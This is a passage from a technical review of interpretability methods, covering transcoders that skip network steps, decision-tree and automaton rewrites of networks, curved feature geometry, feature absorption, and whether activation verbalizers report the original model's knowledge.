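$$\begin{aligned} e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)\end{aligned}$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron, which gives the answer as 1 or 0:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

All nine values have their own directions in the running vector, so layer 1 could read the inputs as well as the four intermediate results. Here are one true and one false case:

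| Input (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, *a* and *b* differ, so *e* = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. In the same way, *h* = 1, and the last neuron returns ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. In the second row, *c* and *d* are equal, so *g* and *h* are both 0 and the last neuron returns ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

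Layer 1 needs the results from layer 0. With the link cut, its neuron receives four zeros and returns ReLU(−1) = 0 for all 16 possible inputs, which is wrong for the four true ones. Connecting that neuron directly to the inputs wouldn't help. Before the ReLU, a neuron's total is a weighted sum plus a constant. The totals for (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) add up to twice the constant, and so do the totals for (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1). A neuron that is active on the first two inputs, which are true, must have a positive constant, so it is also active on at least one of the other two, which are false. Ameisen and colleagues use the same argument to show that a single feature can't detect a general sum, such as "adds up to 5", directly from the two numbers.

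Several neurons in one layer can do it, however, with one for each true case:

$$\begin{aligned} i={}&\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3)\end{aligned}$$

Each term returns 1 for one combination of inputs and 0 for the other 15. Together, the terms form a lookup table, which has no separate step for computing whether *a* and *b* differ.

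Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight correspond to the four true combinations, and each sets the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. One feature is active on a true input, and two or three are active on a false one.

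A graph of this transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to both the intermediate values and the answer, but none from the intermediate values to the answer. Someone who trusted the graph would predict that cutting the link between the layers makes no difference, but in the original network, cutting it makes every answer false.

The per-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, and it kept both steps. Its layer-1 encoder had non-zero weights only for *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and the layer was active only on true inputs. It could have used the original inputs instead, but would then have needed more than one feature.

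### Why shortcuts are cheap

Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\|w_i\|\,a_i\bigr)$$

where *aᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, *c* is a constant, and *wᵢ* consists of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers, the joined vector has length

$$\|w_i\|=\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\dots+1^2}=\sqrt{N}$$

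A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2, because the four vectors are treated as one long vector. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4, so the single feature incurs about half the penalty.

The reduction in the penalty is larger for strongly active features, because tanh(*x*) is nearly equal to *x* for small values but levels off at 1. If *c* times the activation equals 1, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96, for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05, for the four features. Once a feature is strongly active, extra decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty. In a TopK transcoder, which limits only the number of active features, extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit at all.

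This discount makes sense for cross-layer superposition, where one concept should count once. But an early feature gets the same discount when it writes both an intermediate result and the later result that the network computes from it. Nothing in the loss favours the version with the right number of steps. The memorising feature in Olah's experiment had a similar advantage, because it replaced three active features.

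A shallow computation usually needs more units than a deep one, but the penalty applies only to active features. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, a network of the same design would need 21 neurons, while the lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. On a true input, however, copying the network would take 11 active features and the lookup table only one. The size of the transcoder, rather than the penalty, therefore limits the lookup table. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force a transcoder to learn the intermediate steps.

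The penalty may not fully explain the result even in the small network. A transcoder that copied its five neurons would have three active features on each of the four inputs where both XORs are true, one on each of the eight inputs where exactly one XOR is true, and none on the rest. That averages 1.25 per input, compared with about two for the lookup table that training produced. Lange and colleagues had standardised the activations, so the target for an inactive neuron was no longer zero, and this may have changed which solution had the smaller penalty. The experiment clearly shows that a perfect reconstruction can omit a step, but it is weaker evidence about why training produced the lookup table.

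### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. If features can write to later layers with almost no penalty, more of them should be active in the early layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

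Other cross-layer transcoders distribute their active features differently across layers. In the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, the number of active features generally rose from layer to layer before dropping sharply in the last few. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and let one of them distribute 360 active features per token across those layers. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the middle of the network. A version with the same type of feature as in the GPT-2 experiment also peaked in layer 16.

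The results for Qwen still fit the idea that the transcoder has an incentive to use early features to reconstruct the outputs of later layers. When every layer had 10 active features, the first few layers were easy to reconstruct, with only 5 to 12% of the variance unexplained, compared with over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Yet when the number of active features could vary by layer, layer 3 had 13.8, almost as many as layer 16. The final layer had 0.9, partly because features from earlier layers were already reconstructing its output. Zhuo and colleagues cite Lange and colleagues' argument to explain the extra early features. The incentive therefore seems real, but its effect may be much weaker in larger models than in GPT-2.

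Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, sentences from the internet and prompts they wrote themselves. They added up the positive arrows from each layer's features. The running total grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 when they used a cross-layer transcoder.

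Part of this difference comes from how the graph assigns effects to layers. An arrow from a cross-layer feature combines the feature's effects through all the layers it writes to, and the graph assigns them to the layer where the feature reads. Merging seven Copenhagen features into one would therefore move credit to layer 1 even if the merge were correct. The concentration shows that the transcoder merges many steps, but not that it merges the wrong ones.

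Merging steps also makes replacement scores harder to compare. Longer chains score lower, so some of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders on this measure could come from steps they wrongly left out.

### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of free software, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the text and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

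In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". A larger circuit activates this group in response to the phrase "and/or" and, separately, to the context of a software licence. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. Words in the licence also connect directly to the "sell" features, which may reflect memorisation. On this account, much of the prediction comes from general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

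The cross-layer graph also has a feature for "sell" and another active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single words or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features. On this account, the network looks up a memorised sequence. If the wording of the licence were altered, a lookup might fail where general grammar would still help, so the two accounts could lead to different predictions.

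Lange and colleagues tested the verb-list features on 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of these prompts and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features' effect in the network made it predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention produced words such as "publishing" and "printing".

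These results show that the features are not specific to the MIT licence and that the directions they write to affect the network's output. They don't show how the network arrives at "sell". A late feature that promotes present-tense verbs acts almost directly on the next word, so reversing it would probably change the verb's form even if the network had looked the word up.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the per-layer account could be the wrong one. The network might use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure exists only in the per-layer transcoders. In the abstract of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they still call the evidence from language models preliminary. Many of the features that per-layer transcoders learn also depend on the random start. One way to check the verb-list features is to see whether they match single neurons, which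 belong to the network itself. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, such matches make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested.

### Does a missing step matter?

One reader of an earlier version of the paper cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested giving the small network inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder would predict the wrong outputs. Lange agreed that this would be interesting, but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two models can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

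The one-layer formula above supports the reply. As long as all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, fractions included, the formula and the two-step network both return

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(|a-b|+|c-d|-3\bigr)$$

For example, the network and the formula both return 0.4 for (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8). They differ only on some inputs outside that range, such as (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network returns 1 and the formula returns 0. Trying fractions would therefore not reveal the missing step, but cutting the link between the layers would do so at once. The trained transcoder has different weights from the formula and might fail the reader's test sooner.

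Lange also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised sequences. This result is unexplained and fits the theory poorly, because memorised sequences should be the easiest texts for a lookup table.

Another reader asked whether a missing step matters if a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. Lange's answer seems right for anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing the network's interior. The reader also objected that the licence example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that the loss makes such omissions systematic, and that more case studies were under way. The objection is fair for now, because one example can't show how often transcoders skip steps in language models.

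### Changing the transcoder

Lange and colleagues propose several remedies, which they had not tested systematically. One is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and genuine repetition over longer stretches would again need several features. Lindsey and colleagues list such a limit among their open questions, along with what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original network.

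Another remedy is to penalise large differences in activity between layers, but this could make the transcoder learn spurious features for a layer that does little. A third is to reward features whose activations track those of real neurons in the same layer.

Lange and colleagues think the most promising short-term remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors and add the lengths, instead of joining the vectors and measuring the result. A feature that writes to four layers, with vectors each of length 1, would then count as 4 instead of 2, the same as four separate features. Hansen, who has published cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, tried this informally and saw little change in how activity was spread across the layers. The decoder vectors also varied more in length, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

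The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. It caps the penalty for any feature at 1, however many layers the feature writes to. In the earlier example, the penalty for the single feature would rise only from 0.96 to 0.999, while the total penalty for four separate features would still be 3.05. Hansen suggests adding another term to the loss that penalises the length of the decoder vectors directly. This term would have no cap because it would be outside the tanh.

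## What simple organisation is lost when a network is rewritten as another kind of model?

A second model can also reproduce every answer of the original network and still be useless as an explanation because it is too large for anyone to read. A decision tree may need a million leaves to match a network of twenty units if the tree can't express the simple operation the network relies on.

### Parity in twenty units or a million leaves

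The *parity* of a row of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A network can compute it from the sum of the bits. For *n* bits with sum *s*,

$$\mathrm{parity}=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\dots\pm 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-n+1)$$

This takes *n* ReLU units. Each unit gives every bit a weight of 1, and the units differ only in the constant they subtract and in their output weights. As the sum rises, the output zigzags between 0 and 1:

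| Sum | Calculation | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 − 4 + 2 | 1 |

A decision tree that tests one bit at each node must test every bit on every path to compute parity exactly. If a path skipped a bit, changing that bit would change the parity but lead to the same leaf, so the leaf would give a wrong answer for one of the two rows. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2ⁿ possible rows. For 20 bits that is 1,048,576 leaves, compared with 20 units in the network.

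Researchers can usually make a tree much smaller by accepting a few errors, but this doesn't work for parity. If all rows are equally likely, any leaf reached without testing every bit is right exactly half the time. A tree that stops after 19 questions on every path is therefore right only half the time, even though it has 524,288 leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves is right at most 50.05% of the time.

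A linear formula can't approximate parity at all. With two bits, parity is the XOR function from the previous section. Whether *a* is 0 or 1, XOR is true in one of the two remaining cases, so *a* on its own tells a linear formula nothing, and the same goes for *b*. If the bits are 0 or 1 and all four cases are equally likely, the best fit is

$$g(a,b)=\tfrac12+0\cdot a+0\cdot b$$

Someone who read the weights as an explanation would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one always changes the output. The R-squared of this fit is 0, so the reader should at least know not to trust the weights.

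A local formula of the kind that LIME fits can correctly describe the effect of a single change. Near (1, 1), where XOR is 0, changing *b* to 0 raises the output by 1, so *b* gets a weight of −1. Near (0, 1), where XOR is 1, the same change lowers the output by 1, so *b* gets a weight of +1. Neither formula shows why the sign of the weight changes.

The minimum size of an exact copy depends on the kind of model. A tree that can test whether the sum of the bits exceeds a given number needs only 21 leaves, one for each possible sum, and at most five tests per input. TREPAN's tests, which check whether at least a given number of conditions hold, would allow such a tree. A *finite automaton*, which reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, needs only two states, one for an even sum so far and one for an odd sum.

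| Second model | Size of an exact copy for 20 bits |
|---|---|
| Linear formula | None exists |
| Tree that tests single bits | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Tree that tests the sum | 21 leaves |
| Finite automaton | 2 states |

Parity is an extreme case. Craven and Shavlik's small trees agreed with their networks on most test cases, and they could not have done so if the networks had computed anything like the parity of their inputs.

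### Exact trees for whole networks

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) proves that every neural network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree tests whether each first-layer unit is on, one unit at a time. The results make each second-layer unit's total a weighted sum of the original inputs too, so the tree can continue in the same way. Each leaf holds one linear formula.

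*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the same equivalence for fully connected ReLU networks with a single output. It calls the trees *oblique* because each test in them uses a weighted sum of inputs instead of a single input.

Each additional unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units produces 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. But many combinations of answers are impossible, and removing them doesn't change the function. In the parity network, a sum above 5 is also above 4, so only 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations can occur. Pruning produces a tree with 21 leaves that tests the sum, like the one in the table.

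In one of Aytekin's examples, a tiny network learned to approximate *x*² for values between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, and pruning reduced them to five:

| Range of *x* | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This tree is a good explanation. The ranges aren't symmetrical around zero, so Aytekin concludes that the network failed to learn that *x*² is symmetrical. The last row also shows how the network behaves outside the training range, where it returns about 14.5 instead of 25 for *x* = 5.

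The example is easy to read because it has one input, so every question is a comparison such as *x* < 0.32. For an image classifier, each question would be about a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, which is no easier to interpret than the unit it came from. Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches, if the application permits. That would make the tree smaller, but the tree would no longer describe how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. If a network uses smooth functions instead of ReLUs, as many language models do, the exact tree has infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes "might not be a useful result".

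### What layers add

Testing sums was enough to shrink the parity tree, but for some networks no such choice of questions helps. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, constructs an example from the function

$$T(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12)\bigr)$$

As *z* goes from 0 to 1, *T* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, forming one peak. If a network applies *T* twice, the result has two peaks, because the output of the first application covers 0 to 1 once while rising and once while falling. Each further application doubles the number of peaks. Each application uses three units, so 20 applications use 60 units and produce 524,288 peaks.

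If a tree has a fixed answer at each leaf, the number of stretches along a straight line through the inputs on which its answer stays the same is at most the number of its nodes, even if the nodes test weighted sums. It follows from Telgarsky's theorem that there is a set of about a million points of which any tree with up to 262,144 nodes misclassifies at least a quarter. A network with one layer of ReLU units is limited in a similar way, since each unit adds at most one bend. Adding layers can multiply the number of bends instead of just adding to it.

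The parity formula is a zigzag too, and adding layers reduces the number of units it needs. Applying *T* twice to *s*/4 gives the parity of up to four bits. For *s* = 3, the values are 3/4, then 1/2, then 1. Ten applications, with 30 units in total, are enough for 1,000 bits, while the one-layer formula needs 1,000 units. Telgarsky's earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) describes a recurrent network that solves a similar problem by running the same three units repeatedly. This repetition is the simple organisation that a tree can't express, so the tree has to list the results one by one.

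Telgarsky chose these functions because they are hard to approximate, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks whose output oscillates so fast. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that every small network has a reasonably small tree that closely approximates it.

### A curve divided into ten features

Sparse features can also hide a simple operation, though they usually add far less complexity than a million leaves do. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The network receives tokens without their lengths in characters, but it has to track how many characters the current line contains, how long earlier lines were and how long the next word will be. In one prompt, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word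 needs ten characters with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52, so the network predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters in the line so far. One is active between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. For most character counts, two features are active, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

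They then averaged the network's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, a little like a helix, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Position along the curve gives the count. The ten features follow this curve closely, with slight kinks, as a chain of short straight lines can follow a bend.

The network doesn't store the count along a straight line, even though a linear formula can predict the count from its activations with an R-squared of 0.985. Here too, a good fit suggests the wrong mechanism.

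The curve is useful when the network compares the count with the line width. An attention head does this with a dot product. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the point where the line is nearly full. On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let the count *i* and the width *k* be points on a circle:

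$$u(i)=(\cos\theta i,\ \sin\theta i)\qquad v(k)=(\cos\theta k,\ \sin\theta k)$$

If the head rotates *u* by the angle θε, the dot product becomes

$$\cos\bigl(\theta\,(k-i-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain (*k* − *i* = ε). The same rotation works for every width, as long as the range of counts is small enough not to wrap around the circle.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something very similar. The directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head's weights transform them, and close to 1 afterwards when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters.

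When the rotation is described with features, it becomes a table of interactions between every count feature and every width feature. With ten of each, the table would have 100 entries per head, whereas a rotation in a plane needs only one angle. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax", but they think the features may still give a true description of the computation. They also tested the representation by intervening on the six-dimensional part of the activation. Replacing it with the average for another count changed whether the network predicted a line break, while removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. These results show that the network uses this part of the activation, but they don't show whether features or a curve describes it better, because both descriptions refer to the same part.

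The geometric description did help Gurnee and colleagues predict that there were more of these heads. A single head's output can't be more curved than its inputs, so after finding one they expected others, and found them. The counting also depends on several heads. In the first layer, the output of each one lies almost on a straight line and only their sum is curved, so someone who examined the heads one at a time would miss the curve.

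However, Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. They had initially tried to do without them, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Fitting a curve is also easier for a quantity that researchers can measure, such as a character count, than for a vaguer concept.

The curve is itself a simplified model and can fit badly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares an idealised helix with a model's activations on the same kind of task. The R-squared was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the directions of the helix had little effect on line breaks in the shorter range but more on wider lines. The network may have had another source for the count, or the helix may have missed part of how the network stores it. Either way, a description based on the helix alone would be incomplete.

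### Days of the week on a circle

Researchers had found curved structures of this kind before. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger language model, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in the right order, and do the same for the months.

Engels and colleagues explain why sparse autoencoders cut such circles into pieces. Two coordinates are enough to locate a day on the circle, but both will usually be non-zero. If each day has its own feature, only one of the seven has to be active at a time, so a penalty that counts active features favours the seven features over the two coordinates. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions and looking at each group as a whole.

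If the days of the week are arranged on a circle, "two days from Monday" is a turn of about 103 degrees, and the same turn works from any starting day. A model with a separate feature for each day instead needs a table of 49 entries to cover adding one to seven days to each day. Engels and colleagues gave all 49 questions to several models. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent 144 questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 correctly, respectively.

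They then moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. So the angle encodes the day, but the experiment doesn't show that later layers add days by rotating the circle. A network that did this cleanly should have answered all 49 questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a network calculates with it.

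A phrase such as "very early on Monday" falls between days, slightly towards Sunday, which fits a circle better than seven unrelated features. The interpretability company Goodfire found a similar pattern in the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. When the model's answer is Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday.

It is unclear how much of a language model has this kind of structure. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few circles they could interpret. They don't know whether such structures are rare, have too many dimensions for their method, or were among the groups they couldn't interpret.

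### Splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder can also divide a concept that isn't curved. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", rather than a single feature for both. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because a researcher can recognise both features and treat them as a pair.

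*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The same family of autoencoders contains a feature that is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another feature responds to the word "short" in its various forms, and its decoder vector includes some of the direction for "starts with S". If *d*_S and *d*_short stand for the two directions, the activation for the word can be written in either of two ways:

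$$\underbrace{1\cdot d_{\text{S}}+1\cdot d_{\text{short}}}_{\text{two active features}}\;=\;\underbrace{1\cdot(d_{\text{S}}+d_{\text{short}})}_{\text{one active feature}}$$

Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the one on the right has a smaller sparsity penalty. The autoencoder can use one fewer feature this way because every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered all four known features when they were active independently. When they changed the data so that one feature was active only if a particular other one was, absorption appeared, but the other two features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and adjusting their size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

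In Gemma, removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues took the S direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. A researcher who relied on the "starts with S" feature would therefore miss a case the network handles correctly. Chanin and colleagues point out that such gaps would matter more in a feature meant to detect bias or deception.

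### False or needlessly complicated?

Olah separates two complaints about sparse models. One is that the explanation describes a mechanism the network doesn't use. The other is that the mechanism is right but the description is more complicated than necessary, as when many separate features approximate a curved structure. He thinks needless complexity makes the network harder to understand, but he worries more about false mechanisms. He also notes that many complaints involve some of both.

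The tree that tests single bits has both faults. Removing the unit that computes ReLU(*s* − 10) from the parity network changes the output for all 431,910 rows with a sum of 11 or more, but no single part of the tree corresponds to that unit. The tree gives the right parity for every row without computing the sum that the network uses.

Aytekin's trees are closer to the network's mechanism because each question in a tree corresponds to one of the network's units. But the trees compute later units' totals directly from the inputs, so they don't show one layer using another's results. A cross-layer transcoder can similarly merge several steps into one.

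The only problem with the ten character-count features and the two features for L seems to be needless complexity. The same seems true of the seven weekday features, if the network really calculates with the circle.

Absorption is harder to classify. The autoencoder's reconstruction is correct, and someone who examined every decoder vector would find the S direction inside the "short" feature. But people usually read the labels. Anyone who took the label "starts with S" literally would expect the network to stop naming the first letter of "short" if the "starts with S" feature were switched off. It wouldn't, because that feature is already off for "short". The explanation is false for that reader, which is an exception to Olah's view that an autoencoder with readable features doesn't mislead.

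Olah's priority is reasonable, since an account that is true but complicated can be simplified later. But needless complexity can also lead to error, because people shorten explanations that are too long to read, as researchers do when they prune attribution graphs, and the short version may be false even if the long one was true. Vidal and Ferry note that researchers commonly use simplicity as a proxy for transparency, on the grounds that models with fewer features and interactions are easier for people to check. Some methods try to find simpler structure by decomposing the network's own weights.

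### An extraction that makes a network simpler

Rewriting a network as another kind of model can also reveal organisation that is hard to see in the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, convert recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences into finite automata. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its state, after each symbol.

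The method relies on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular sequence is acceptable, which can be answered by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it is wrong, L* needs a counterexample. This second question is much harder to answer because nobody can test every possible sequence.

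Weiss and colleagues therefore build another automaton for comparison by dividing the network's state vectors into regions. They run the network on any sequence that the two automata classify differently. If the automaton from L* is wrong, they give the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the comparison automaton is wrong, they divide one of its regions and compare again. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

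Suppose a network accepts a sequence of bits if it contains an odd number of ones. L* might first propose an automaton with one state that rejects everything. The network accepts the sequence "1", which is a counterexample. L* can then propose an automaton with two states, in which a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. If the network computes parity correctly, no further counterexample exists. The automaton describes the network's behaviour with two states, while the network's own state vector may contain hundreds of numbers.

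L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, and every counterexample comes from running the network. So each state in the final automaton is justified by an actual input. Earlier methods fixed the regions in advance, and a poor choice could add states unrelated to the network's behaviour.

Extracting automata also exposed errors in some networks that had scored 100% on both their training and test data. These networks hadn't learned the intended rule, and extraction produced sequences that they misclassified. A decision tree fitted to the same data might have missed these errors, whereas the search for counterexamples looks for disagreements.

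Weiss and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on simple formal languages, which suit finite automata. No finite automaton can match a network that counts without limit, for example to check whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced. Some extractions produced more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues had to set limits on time or size. Agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network on every sequence.

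An automaton that gives the same answers as a network may not describe how the network computes them. One network might switch between "even" and "odd" after each 1, while another counts the 1s and works out the parity from the total. Both give the same answers, so L* will extract the same two-state automaton from each.

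## When a language model writes the explanation, whose knowledge does it report?

An automaton or a decision tree contains only what researchers got out of the network by querying it. A verbalizer is a language model that had already learned about the world before it was used to describe another network. If it receives an activation and writes that the text is about the currency of the United States, the dollar, the word "dollar" could come from the activation or from the verbalizer's training.

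### How a verbalizer receives an activation

Each token of a prompt enters a language model as a vector, so researchers can put a placeholder token in the verbalizer's prompt and replace its vector with an activation from the original model. The verbalizer then answers the prompt as usual. If the two models represent information differently, researchers also have to train a map from one model's vectors to the other's.

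*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares Patchscopes, which needs no training, with a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. For Patchscopes, the researchers inserted one token's activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the result as correct if any answer was right. The trained verbalizer received the activations of all the input tokens at one layer and gave a single answer. In most tests, the original network and the verbalizer started as the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

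### Answering from the text alone

Six sets of questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers ask for facts about something in the input, such as the currency of the United States or the sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues added a baseline that had no access to activations. They gave the same language model the input text and the question, and let it answer. The average scores were:

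| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes scored this well only because it had many attempts at each question. When Li and colleagues inserted Llama's activations at only one layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the task.

The verbalizers never saw the input text, so they must have used the activations. But the activation may have supplied only "United States", and the verbalizer may have added "dollar" from its own knowledge. When both models have learned the same facts, these questions can't show which one supplied "dollar". A perfect report of what the original network had learned would repeat that network's mistakes, so it should score about as well as the baseline, not better.

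Li and colleagues also showed that a verbalizer could work by recovering the input text. They trained another model to rebuild the input from Llama's activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from the web. Then they asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the rebuilt text. When the text was rebuilt from the activations of all tokens, Llama's average score over the six tasks was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer at that layer. Text rebuilt from a single token's activation was much less accurate, and the average score fell to about 0.26. The experiment shows that verbalizers could get such scores without reporting anything the original network had added to its input, though it doesn't prove that they work this way.

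### Facts that only one model has learned

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of biographies and interviews of fictional people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the original network, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. If the verbalizer then answers correctly, it should be drawing on the original network, unless it can guess.

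There were three versions. In the first, the facts fit the person's name, so a reader could guess many of them from stereotypes. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, the names and the facts were both inventions, such as countries that don't exist. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the scores for Llama were:

| Facts in the biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
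|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained verbalizer named the right country for 72% of people when the countries fit the names, but for only 3% after the countries were shuffled. Even when it received activations from the network that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers fit the original facts better. It was therefore mostly reporting its own associations with the names. Patchscopes did somewhat better on shuffled sports and board games, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers and the many attempts Patchscopes made.

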